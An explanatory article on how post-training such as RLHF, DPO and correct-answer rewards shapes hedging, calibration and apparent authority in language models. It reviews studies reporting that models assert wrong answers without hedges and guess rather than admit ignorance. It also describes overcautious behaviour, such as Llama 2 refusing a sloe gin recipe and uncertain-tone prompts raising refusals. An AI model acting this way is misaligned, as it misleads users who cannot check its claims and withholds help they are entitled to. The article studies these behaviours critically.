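# How alignment post-training affects hedging in language models and how authoritative they seem

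## What do hedging, balance and perceived authority mean?

A large language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, is first trained to predict text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions in ways people find useful and safe. Researchers call this later phase post-training, or alignment training when the aim is to bring the model's behaviour into line with what people want. It affects both the accuracy of the answers and their manner, meaning how often the model qualifies a factual claim, whether it takes a side when people disagree, and how sure it sounds. Many users ask about things they could not check for themselves, so the manner of an answer can shape what they believe whether or not the answer is right.

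Two questions show the main styles. One has a settled answer and the other divides people who may agree on most of the facts.

| | What is the capital of Mauritania? | Should taxes be increased on the wealthy? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | It's Nouakchott. | Yes, they should. |
| Hedged | I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott. | I think they probably should, though I'm not certain. |
| Balanced | Some people consider Nouakchott the capital, while others favour Nouadhibou. | Supporters expect money for public services and a fairer system. Opponents expect less investment and an outflow of capital. The decision depends on how one weighs these. |

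The plain and hedged answers about Mauritania come from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models express certainty and how people respond. The balanced answer on taxes condenses a sample answer in OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The other three answers are illustrations. One of them, the balanced answer about Mauritania, is deliberately silly because it reports a disagreement about the capital that does not exist. OpenAI tells its models to avoid this kind of "false neutrality".

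### Hedges, balance and disclaimers

A hedge, such as "perhaps", "might" or "I think", lowers commitment to a claim, while a booster, such as "certainly", "clearly" or "I'm sure", raises it. Both terms come from linguistics, where Hyland (2005), in *Stance and engagement*, studied their use in 240 research articles across eight disciplines. Studies of language models often call them weakeners and strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues catalogued 105 weakeners and 76 strengtheners in the output of nine models from 2023, along with some in-between phrases on which readers differed widely. A plain statement has neither a hedge nor a booster, though a reader may still take it as certain.

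A balanced answer sets out more than one side of a contested question without choosing between them. It can look a lot like hedging, since both avoid a flat assertion, but a hedge such as "Maybe it's Nouakchott" expresses doubt about a claim, while the balanced answer on taxes describes disagreement among people. A balanced answer doesn't have to express any doubt. "Supporters certainly care about fairness, and opponents are clearly worried about investment" uses two boosters, "certainly" and "clearly", without taking a side. An answer can also hedge while taking a side, as in "I think they probably should".

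Measurements sometimes combine hedging and balance. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) includes a score for how often a model acknowledges opposing perspectives, and the automated grader counts "qualifications, caveats, or uncertainty" towards it. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 46%, which could include both balance and hedging, and the score does not separate them.

A disclaimer is a general warning about the system or the topic, and it does not identify which claim is doubtful. ChatGPT displays a notice that users should check important facts, but the notice appears with right and wrong answers alike, so it cannot help users tell them apart. OpenAI also asks its models to include short disclaimers in answers on legal, medical and financial matters. Its sample answer to a user who gets dizzy on standing up hedges one diagnosis, describing such dizziness as "typically the result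 of" a drop in blood pressure, and then adds a disclaimer by recommending a doctor if the episodes are sudden or frequent.

Hedges do not always express doubt. Hyland found that academics hedge partly out of deference, to leave colleagues room to disagree. People also hedge more when they address a boss or a teacher, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models put uncertainty into words. Ulmer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions while varying the roles in the conversation. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in one form (words or numbers) or not at all. When the model played a citizen speaking to a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms.

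### Three kinds of confidence

Internal confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can compute it from the probabilities that the model gives to each option letter. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, rescale these so that the options sum to one, and take the largest:

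$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}, \qquad c = \max_k p_k$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to option $k$, and $c$ is the model's confidence. Companies often keep these numbers private. When they do, researchers can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If seven out of ten are B, the confidence in B is 0.7. Open-ended answers are harder because there is no short list of options to compare. Researchers can average the probabilities of the words in the answer, but that average tends to measure how fluent the text is.

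Verbalised confidence is the confidence that a model's wording conveys, either as a number ("73%") or as a phrase ("I'm fairly sure"). It may not match the probability the model assigns internally. For example, a model can assign an answer a probability of 0.5 and still write "It's Nouakchott" with no qualification.

Perceived confidence is how confident the model seems to a reader, judging by its wording. Terranova and colleagues showed ten crowdworkers in each of seven languages answers with varying degrees of certainty, and asked for the lowest and highest probability that the model seemed to assign to each answer. The English speakers' ranges averaged 23 percentage points wide, so even one reader takes a phrase to cover a range of probabilities. Differences between people are larger. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and interpreted "possible" to mean anything from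 17% to 89%.

The word "perceived" can cover two judgements. The crowdworkers estimated how sure the model seemed, while other studies ask readers how likely its answer is to be correct. A reader could find a model very sure of itself and still think it wrong. The calibration gap uses readers' estimates of correctness. It is the difference between how well a model's internal confidence tracks its accuracy and how well readers' confidence in its answers tracks that accuracy.

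### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy. If a model gives many answers at a confidence of 0.45, about 45 in every 100 of them should be right. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

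$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total.

Suppose a model gives ten answers. It attaches 90% confidence to five of them, and three of those are right, an accuracy of 60%. It attaches 50% to the other five, and four of those are right, an accuracy of 80%. Each bin is off by 30 points and holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30. Overall, though, the model was right seven times out of ten and its average confidence was 70%. The averages match perfectly while the model is too sure in one bin and not sure enough in the other. (Ten answers are far too few for a real estimate, of course.)

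A low ECE is not enough to make confidence useful. A model that gave 70% confidence to each of those ten answers would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not show which three were wrong. It would lack what researchers call discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence. They often measure this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Because all its answers tie, this model would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

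ECE is calculated from numbers, so a phrase like "probably" must first be assigned a probability, and the result depends on that choice. Terranova and colleagues fit a distribution of probabilities to each phrase using ranges from their crowdworkers. Ulmer and colleagues avoid the conversion by using Yule's Y, which is 1 when boosters appear only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones, and −1 when the pattern is reversed.

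### Authority, trust and reliance

Perceived authority is the extent to which readers consider a source competent and worth deferring to, whether or not it is right. Writers know that wording can create this impression. In an interview with Hyland, a sociologist spoke of "building a façade of authority" and of wanting to sound committed even when uncertain. Perceived authority is easy to confuse with three related ideas, each of which studies measure differently.

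Trust is an attitude, and researchers mostly measure it by asking people about it. In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro and Veltri (2025) built a trust questionnaire and interpreted its two components as closeness with the model and reliance on it. The label "reliance" is a little misleading, since a questionnaire records what people report about themselves rather than what they do.

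Reliance, strictly, is the behaviour of acting on an answer without checking it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured how appropriately people follow AI advice. In 20 of them, participants first decided alone, then saw the advice, then had a chance to change their minds. Someone who accepts wrong advice over-relies, and someone who rejects correct advice under-relies. The first decision matters because a participant who already had the right answer before the AI gave the same one may not have relied on it at all.

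*LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of how readers judge research summaries, treats trustworthiness as a quality of the system, distinct from the user's attitude or behaviour. For factual questions, the obvious measure of trustworthiness is accuracy against known answers. Trustworthiness, attitude and behaviour need not change together. People can distrust a tool that their job requires them to use, and they can trust a tool highly because it agrees with them.

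Perceived authority is the least well measured of the three. The most common self-reports that Raees and Papangelis found cover confidence, trust, mental demand, usefulness and understanding, but not authority. Claims about authority therefore often have to rest on trust ratings or reliance, which are imperfect substitutes. For example, a person may follow a model's answer simply because looking it up elsewhere is a nuisance.

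People ordinarily judge a claim by how plausible its content is and how reliable its source is, according to the account of communication that Ulmer and colleagues adopt. A reader with no background in a subject has little basis for judging the content of a model's response, and the source is hard to assess because users have little access to whatever produced it. Unless they check elsewhere, they are left with the response's style, meaning its fluency and apparent certainty. Research that Ulmer and colleagues cite suggests that even users who know that models make things up check only when the stakes are high. Between people, confident speakers who turn out to be wrong lose more credibility than cautious ones, but only if the listener finds out about the error.

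Zhou and colleagues tested how the wording of a reply affects whether people rely on it. They picked the hardest country capitals from a trivia site, so that participants would rarely know the answer, and showed them only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's…". The 25 participants then chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. This design isolates the effect of wording almost completely, but it removes nearly everything else a real reader would see.

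### Post-training in outline

The first phase of training, text prediction, produces the base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, and developers have three main ways of doing this.

The simplest post-training method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example questions with good answers and train the model to produce similar answers. If the example answers often use phrases like "certainly" or "it depends", the model learns to use them often too.

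In preference learning, raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer and score them accordingly. They then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

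Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs no rater, because a program can assign the reward by comparing a mathematics answer with the known result or running tests on a piece of code. How hedging affects the reward, if at all, depends on what the program scores.

Many current models go through all three stages, and developers add variations. Anthropic, for example, uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a written list of character traits, including one about discussing politics without partisan stances. Outside training, it also puts instructions on political balance in the system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation begins. So when a finished assistant hedges more or less than its base model, reinforcement learning is only one possible cause. For OpenAI's GPT-3 family, Zhou and colleagues had a separate model for each stage (base, fine-tuned on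 examples, and trained with RLHF). For Meta's Llama 2, they had only the base model and the version that had been through both later stages, so a difference between those two could come from either stage.

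## Why can the same kind of training make a model hedge more or less?

One early study found that RLHF made a model hedge too much, while another found that it made models replace hedges with boosters. Both findings concern doubt about facts, as in "I think it's Nouakchott", not balanced answers to political questions. Newer models have since replaced the ones studied, which date from 2022 and 2023, but the reason RLHF can have either effect still applies to current training.

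*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that InstructGPT could "overly hedge". OpenAI had made this assistant from the base model GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 answered that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and the ball would bounce off. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably just explode, but InstructGPT replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the outcome, listed the factors involved, and offered several possibilities, from a cracked pumpkin to an obliterated one.

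The researchers suspected that their own instructions had contributed to the hedging. They had told the people who compared answers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit the limits of one's knowledge. Those people may have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model would then have learned to score such answers highly. The explanation is plausible, but the paper illustrates the hedging with hand-picked examples and does not measure how often it occurs. Another result is consistent with the explanation. When the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, the RLHF models leaned towards safe, uninformative answers over confident falsehoods, and GPT-3 was worse at this.

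Zhou and colleagues counted hedges and boosters, and found that in both the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the base models used more hedges while the RLHF models used more boosters. The GPT-3 version trained only on example answers still leaned towards hedges, which suggests that the change came with RLHF. Of the nine finished models in the study's main test, six used significantly more boosters than hedges, but the smallest Llama 2 model and Claude Instant were exceptions and used more hedges.

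These results don't strictly contradict each other. Zhou and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and 40 of their 49 prompt wordings asked the model to express its certainty, so their comparison mostly shows which kind of marker a model uses when asked for one. The pumpkin question put to InstructGPT didn't ask for one. A model could favour boosters on exam questions and still hedge on everyday ones. Even so, OpenAI used the same broad method to train both InstructGPT and the GPT-3 models that Zhou and colleagues compared, so that method can produce either result.

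### From raters' choices to a model's habits

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A reward model then had to turn those rankings into a score for any answer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

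where $x$ is the question, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, and $r$ is the score. Only the difference between the scores matters. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, an answer one point ahead wins about 73% of the time, and an answer two points ahead wins about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

This formula has no term for hedging. The score reflects whatever features set the winning answers apart, including ones that nobody meant to reward. Hedged wording will therefore tend to raise the score if raters chose hedged answers more often, and lower it if they favored unhedged ones.

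A fairly small set of comparisons can change which style scores well. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, note that production RLHF still relies on Bradley-Terry reward models. They took one that was nearly indifferent to politeness and trained it on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, always labelling the politer one as the winner. The model learned to favour politeness, but it also began to score harmful advice above sound advice in about 10% of 799 test pairs. The original model had not done so in any of them.

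Once they have a reward model, developers train the assistant to score highly without moving too far from a reference model, which is usually the assistant as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. They limit the movement because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it learned from. Formally, they look for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

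The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give the best possible solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

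$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

An invented case shows how much this can do to hedging. Suppose the reference model hedges in 30% of its answers to a question, $\beta$ is 0.5, and the reward depends only on whether the answer hedges. If a hedged answer scores one point lower than an unhedged one, its exponential factor is smaller by a ratio of $e^{-1/0.5} = e^{-2}$, or about 0.135. The new rate of hedging is

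$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.135}{0.3 \times 0.135 + 0.7} \approx 0.05$$

or about 5%. If a hedged answer scores one point higher, the ratio is $e^{2}$, or about 7.39, and the same calculation gives about 76%. The algorithm, the starting model and $\beta$ are identical in the two cases. Only the sign of the raters' preference differs.

The training also exaggerates the raters' preference. Raters with a one-point preference for unhedged answers would still pick the hedged answer 27% of the time, but the trained model hedges only 5% of the time. With a smaller $\beta$, a much weaker preference has the same effect. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a 55 to 45 split against hedging, which is a gap of only 0.2 points, also cuts the hedging rate from 30% to about 5%.

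The starting point matters as well. If the reference model hedges in only 1% of its answers, a one-point bonus with $\beta$ at 0.5 raises the rate to just 7%. Developers who write very few hedges into their example answers therefore make it harder for later training to bring hedging back. (Real training is messier than this. It rarely reaches the exact optimum, and the reward depends on many features of an answer at once.)

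DPO aims at the same optimum by a shorter route. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward, which gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers. Developers can then put the remaining term into the Bradley-Terry model and adjust the assistant itself until the raters' choices become probable. A tendency to hedge in the preferred answers will affect the assistant either way.

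DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, nevertheless calls confident fabrication a "structural consequence" of RLHF, arguing that raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty. The essay supports this with example conversations and earlier literature but does not measure raters' choices. If raters do penalise doubt, RLHF will pass that penalty on to the model and probably amplify it. But the penalty has to come from the raters, and OpenAI had told its raters to do the opposite. DeVilling also suggests training raters to penalise unjustified assertions, which would work through the same kind of preference data.

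### What human raters preferred

Zhou and colleagues looked for the source of the boosters in the reward itself. They took an open reward model from OpenAssistant, a project that builds assistants in public, and gave it questions about capital cities along with short openings such as "I think it's". Across 183 of these pairs, built from 30 common phrasings, the average scores were:

| Wording | Average reward score |
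|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 |
| With a booster | 0.82 |
| With a hedge | −1.86 |

Plain wording scored almost six points higher than hedged wording. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale, raters would choose the plain wording more than 99% of the time.

Actual raters were far less one-sided. Zhou and colleagues examined the preference data behind the reward model, which included answers to questions, summaries and conversations with an assistant. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Even if the 9% means percentage points, the gap is less than 0.2 points on the Bradley-Terry scale.

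The short openings probably explain much of the mismatch. The reward model was trained on whole texts, and "I think it's" alone is barely an answer. The score for that fragment shows that the model reacts to hedged wording, but it is a poor guide to how much one "I think" would lower the score of a full paragraph.

With a low $\beta$, even the small bias in the human data could cause a large change in behaviour. But the data do not show that raters disliked the hedges themselves. Answers with more hedging may also have other faults, and raters may have rejected them for those faults.

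The raters did not favour boosters either. Boosters were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and raters preferred plain texts to boosted ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the bias is against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty. That may be enough to explain the reversal they found. If training removes hedges faster than boosters, a model can end up with more boosters than hedges even though raters did not reward boosters.

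In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) avoided the problem of comparing different answers by deliberately varying the tone. They gave five models hidden instructions to sound uncertain or authoritative, and others that varied the complexity of the language. One group of crowdworkers then rated the answers' quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error.

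Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without a tone instruction, although the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Raters can't penalise mistakes they don't notice, so a reward model trained on their choices may score an assertive mistake higher than a cautious correct answer.

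Ratings of assertiveness and quality also rose together, with a correlation of 0.68, but which caused which is unclear, since a good answer may simply sound more assertive. Instructing the model to sound uncertain raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and refusals lowered quality ratings more than any other fault the team studied. Some of the poor ratings for cautious answers were therefore probably due to refusals rather than hedging.

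Hosking and colleagues found only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. At a given level of quality, Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models, but those models differed from it in many other ways. Llama 2 could also be very timid. When asked how to make sloe gin, with no instruction about tone, it gave no recipe and warned that making it might be illegal in some places and that some recipes might contain toxic ingredients. Those warnings are closer to disclaimers than to hedges, and they may well come from safety training. If so, the same post-training can make a model sound surer of its facts while adding general warnings.

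### When the rater is another model

Many developers now use AI judges instead of human raters because models can label large sets of answers cheaply. Work from late 2026 shows that these judges can favour or penalise hedging.

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to rewrite 96 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model that answers questions about images. They changed "there is" to "there appears to be", for example, and added an opening phrase about the visual information and a sentence of filler to each answer. The claims about the image stayed the same. Three judges (Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5) all scored the rewritten answers higher, by about 0.2 points on average. The opening phrase and the filler may have contributed, so this test does not isolate the effect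 of the hedges.

The team then checked for the same bias in training data. In a large public set of answers about images, rated by GPT-4V (an older OpenAI model), the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. The team compared only answers of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

They then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on preferences labelled by an AI judge, and measured how many of its answers contained at least one hedge:

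| Test of answers about images | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench | 11% | 55% |
| AMBER | 79% | 98% |
| Object HalBench | 77% | 100% |

The total number of hedges rose 2.3-fold. This count includes words such as "slightly" and "indicating", which do not always express doubt. But "seems to be" became about four times as common, so the model did learn to express doubt more often.

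The team also chose preferred answers without a judge. They used the model's internal activity to identify which concepts it had detected in the image, then scored each answer by how well its concepts matched those. The preferred answers then contained only 1.02 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. So the extra hedging in the answers the judge preferred came from the judge's ratings, not from hedged answers matching the images better.

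AI judges of scientific papers showed the opposite tendency. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Opus 5 to write a more confident and a less confident version of each of 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, without changing the scientific content. The less confident versions averaged 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 0.8 in the more confident versions and 1.5 in the originals.

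All six AI reviewers gave the higher score to the confident version more often than to the less confident one, 1.3 to 7 times as often. The effect was strongest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and about 3% only in the less confident one.

Hedges mattered more than boosters here too. When the researchers added hedges to the confident versions and changed nothing else, scores fell for all three reviewers they tested. Removing boosters had a smaller effect, which was significant for only one reviewer, and adding boosters to the less confident versions did not reliably raise scores.

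The ninefold increase in hedges may have changed what some claims meant. The less confident versions scored 0.895 out of 1 on an automatic check of factual consistency, the lowest of any rewrite, although their score rose to 0.935 once the researchers removed the hedges and boosters. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did not train a model on these reviews, but someone who did would expect it to hedge less.

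GPT-5.5, a judge in both studies, gave higher scores to the rewritten answers about images, which included hedges, but lower scores to papers with added hedges. A judge's preference about hedging can therefore vary by task. One possible reason is that judging image descriptions involves checking for invented objects, and "there appears to be a dog" is a smaller mistake than "there is a dog" when the picture has no dog. Reviewing a paper involves checking for strong evidence and a clear contribution, and a judge may treat cautious wording as a sign that these are missing. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, the task and instructions matter as much as the choice of judge. OpenAI had a similar suspicion about the instructions it gave its human raters.

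### Rewards for correct answers

When a program replaces the rater and gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, tone no longer affects the score. But admitting ignorance earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so this reward favors guessing over saying "I don't know."

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares right-or-wrong grading of language models to an exam that gives no marks for a blank. A student who is 20% sure of an answer expects 0.2 points from writing it down and nothing from writing "I don't know", so guessing is better. The paper proves that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

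Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions without guessing. On the other 30, one says "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 6 right. Right-or-wrong grading gives the first model 70 points and the second 76, even though the second also made 24 false statements. If graders subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the second model would score 52. Kalai and colleagues propose penalties of this kind, with the size stated in the question so that the model can work out when a guess is worth the risk. Other researchers have built rewards for calibration into training itself.

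Kalai and colleagues apply the argument mainly to the public tests that developers use to compare models, because these tests influence what developers train for. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, applied the argument directly to post-training, which he said treats "I don't know" as just as bad as an error.

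Developers can add a single test for overusing "Certainly" at the start of answers and train the habit away, because dropping the word hardly affects a model's results on anything else. Admitting ignorance is harder to encourage because it lowers a model's score on nearly every major test.

The argument applies most clearly to abstaining, which differs from hedging. A program that looks only for the name of the capital will mark "It's Nouakchott" and "I think it's Nouakchott" as equally correct, and both "I don't know" and "It's Nouadhibou" as failures. In the earlier formula, the reward gap between the hedged and plain answers is zero, so the best solution keeps them in the same proportion as in the reference model. A reward for correct answers can therefore push a model to guess instead of saying "I don't know", without pushing it to add or drop "I think".

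## Do post-trained models hedge when they are likely to be wrong?

A wrong guess does less harm if it is worded as a guess. On factual questions, recent models hedge somewhat more often when they are wrong than when they are right, but most of their wrong answers contain no hedge. Their internal confidence isn't a reliable sign that an answer is wrong either, because post-training can raise it for wrong answers as well as right ones.

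### Hedges that nobody asked for

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) examined how models word their answers when nobody asks how sure they are. The researchers tested five models whose weights anyone can download: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B, gpt-oss-120b and two generations of Google's Gemma (Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B). They asked each model 142 factual questions twice, once in full and once with the key detail missing, and told it to answer accurately and concisely. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

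The sensible response to the incomplete version is to ask which chief. The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer 34% of the time. Otherwise they answered, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions.

Two raters sorted the answers into hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") and a middle category for everything else. Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 44% for all answers, so a hedge was some reason to doubt an answer. But unhedged answers were wrong 40% of the time, only slightly less often than answers overall, so the lack of a hedge was weak evidence that an answer was right.

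The discrimination measure introduced earlier, the AUROC, quantifies this by comparing randomly chosen pairs of one wrong and one right answer. In about 22% of pairs only the wrong answer has a hedge, and in about 8% only the right one does. The other 70% are ties, which count as half, so the score is roughly 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.57. Sadi and colleagues, who also used the assertive category, got 0.56, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

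Some questions were incomplete, such as one that referred to "this chief" with no indication of who that was. A model can detect the missing context from the question alone, without having to assess its own memory. But wrong answers to incomplete questions contained hedges only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% against 22.3%), a difference that could easily be chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or said what the model had assumed.

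The same models added disclaimers much more often. On 50 separate safety questions, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia, 91% of answers to an anonymous user included a safety warning.

The 75.3% figure is probably too high. The middle category included words such as "likely" and "generally", which are hedges by most definitions, and the instruction to be concise may have discouraged hedging. The raters agreed only moderately on wording at first, then reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and rescoring the answers. Gemma 4 left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged, while its predecessor Gemma 3 left 81%. Since the study included no base models, it can't show how much of this behaviour comes from post-training.

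Older models rarely marked their confidence either. When Zhou and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023 without asking about certainty, only 5% of the answers contained a hedge or a booster. That figure isn't directly comparable with the newer ones, because a multiple-choice question can be answered with just "(A)". When the prompt asked the models to state their certainty, 65% of answers contained a marker. Answers with boosters were right more often than those with hedges (53% against 32%, where guessing would score 25%), but nearly half of the boosted answers were still wrong.

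### Whether hedges match internal confidence

A hedge on a right answer may still be appropriate, because the model may have been unsure and guessed correctly. Some researchers therefore compare hedges with a model's internal confidence instead of its accuracy. Liu and Cohan (2026) made this comparison for 13 models on 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They told the models to hedge when uncertain, so they measured hedging on request rather than everyday wording.

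They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of further sampled answers that did not contradict it, as judged by another model. They then averaged these estimates over all the sentences containing a particular hedge. This method defines each hedge by how the model uses it, so a model could do well on the test by consistently using "perhaps" when it is 90% confident, even though that would mislead people.

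Models used markers such as "probably" fairly consistently within one set of questions and less consistently across sets. For GPT-5, the average confidence behind a marker differed from the confidence behind new sentences using it by 0.11 when the questions came from the same set and by 0.26 when they came from a different set. Knowing how much confidence is behind a model's "probably" in a trivia quiz is therefore of limited help in interpreting the word in a medical answer.

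A model's different markers also reflected similar levels of confidence. Within a set of questions, the confidence levels behind the markers typically varied by only 8% to 29% of their average, although the confidence of individual sentences ranged from near 0 to 1. Many models ranked their markers in much the same order from one set to the next, with a correlation of 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. But these correlations dropped to 0.39 and 0.27 when "no hedge" was not counted as a marker. So whether these two models hedged was usually a consistent sign of their confidence, but which hedge they chose added little information.

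Models may hedge poorly partly because they have trouble matching words to a level of confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts to describe, so the models didn't have to judge their own confidence. The models picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another phrase for how certain the forecast was. They mostly chose the same phrase each time they saw the same forecast, but the order of the phrases often didn't match the order of the numbers, especially for certainty. Giving the models the exact statistics didn't solve the problem.

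Six of the nine models had eight billion parameters or fewer, though the nine also included GPT-5.4. The scoring was also a little harsh, because a model lost points if it never used one of the phrases. Even the vaguest forecasts had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, so a model could reasonably not call them "completely uncertain".

### Higher confidence in wrong answers

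A model can also fail to hedge because its internal confidence gives no sign of doubt. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions, meaning the versions that had been through post-training. They used 22,267 factual questions, and defined confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer:

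$$\bar p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. An answer counted as confident if $\bar p$ was at least 0.95. This standard is looser than it sounds, because tokens that only complete a name can raise $\bar p$. Suppose a name takes four tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.82 and the other three almost 1. Then $\bar p$ is about 0.95, although the model put an 18% probability on starting its answer differently.

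The results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were:

| | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence 95% or more | 1,406 | 4,996 |
| Wrong, confidence 95% or more | 38 | 596 |
| Right, lower confidence | 10,910 | 5,157 |
| Wrong, lower confidence | 9,909 | 11,494 |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 45.6% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.018 | 0.262 |

Confident errors rose 15.7-fold after tuning, from a very low start, but still made up only 2.7% of all answers. They rose because the tuned model gave nearly four times as many high-confidence answers and the share of those that were wrong grew about fourfold, from 2.6% to 10.7%. Its high-confidence answers were still usually right, but the model was overconfident in them.

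Across the five pairs, confident errors rose between 10-fold (Mistral-Nemo-12B) and 35-fold (Qwen3-8B). After tuning, about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's confident answers were wrong.

Some of the increase in confident errors could come from formatting. A tuned model normally receives questions inside a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Huang and colleagues removed the template from three tuned models, and all three still made more confident errors than their base models. Removing it lowered the ratio of tuned-model to base-model confident errors from 10.0 to 4.1 for Qwen3-8B, from 35.4 to 6.0 for Llama 3 8B, and from 25.9 to 13.7 for Mistral-7B.

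Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. That seems right for Mistral-7B. But for Llama 3 8B, adding the template multiplied the errors by about six, on top of a similar increase from the change in weights. The comparison is also imperfect, because the base models' prompt contained two worked examples and the tuned models' bare prompt had none.

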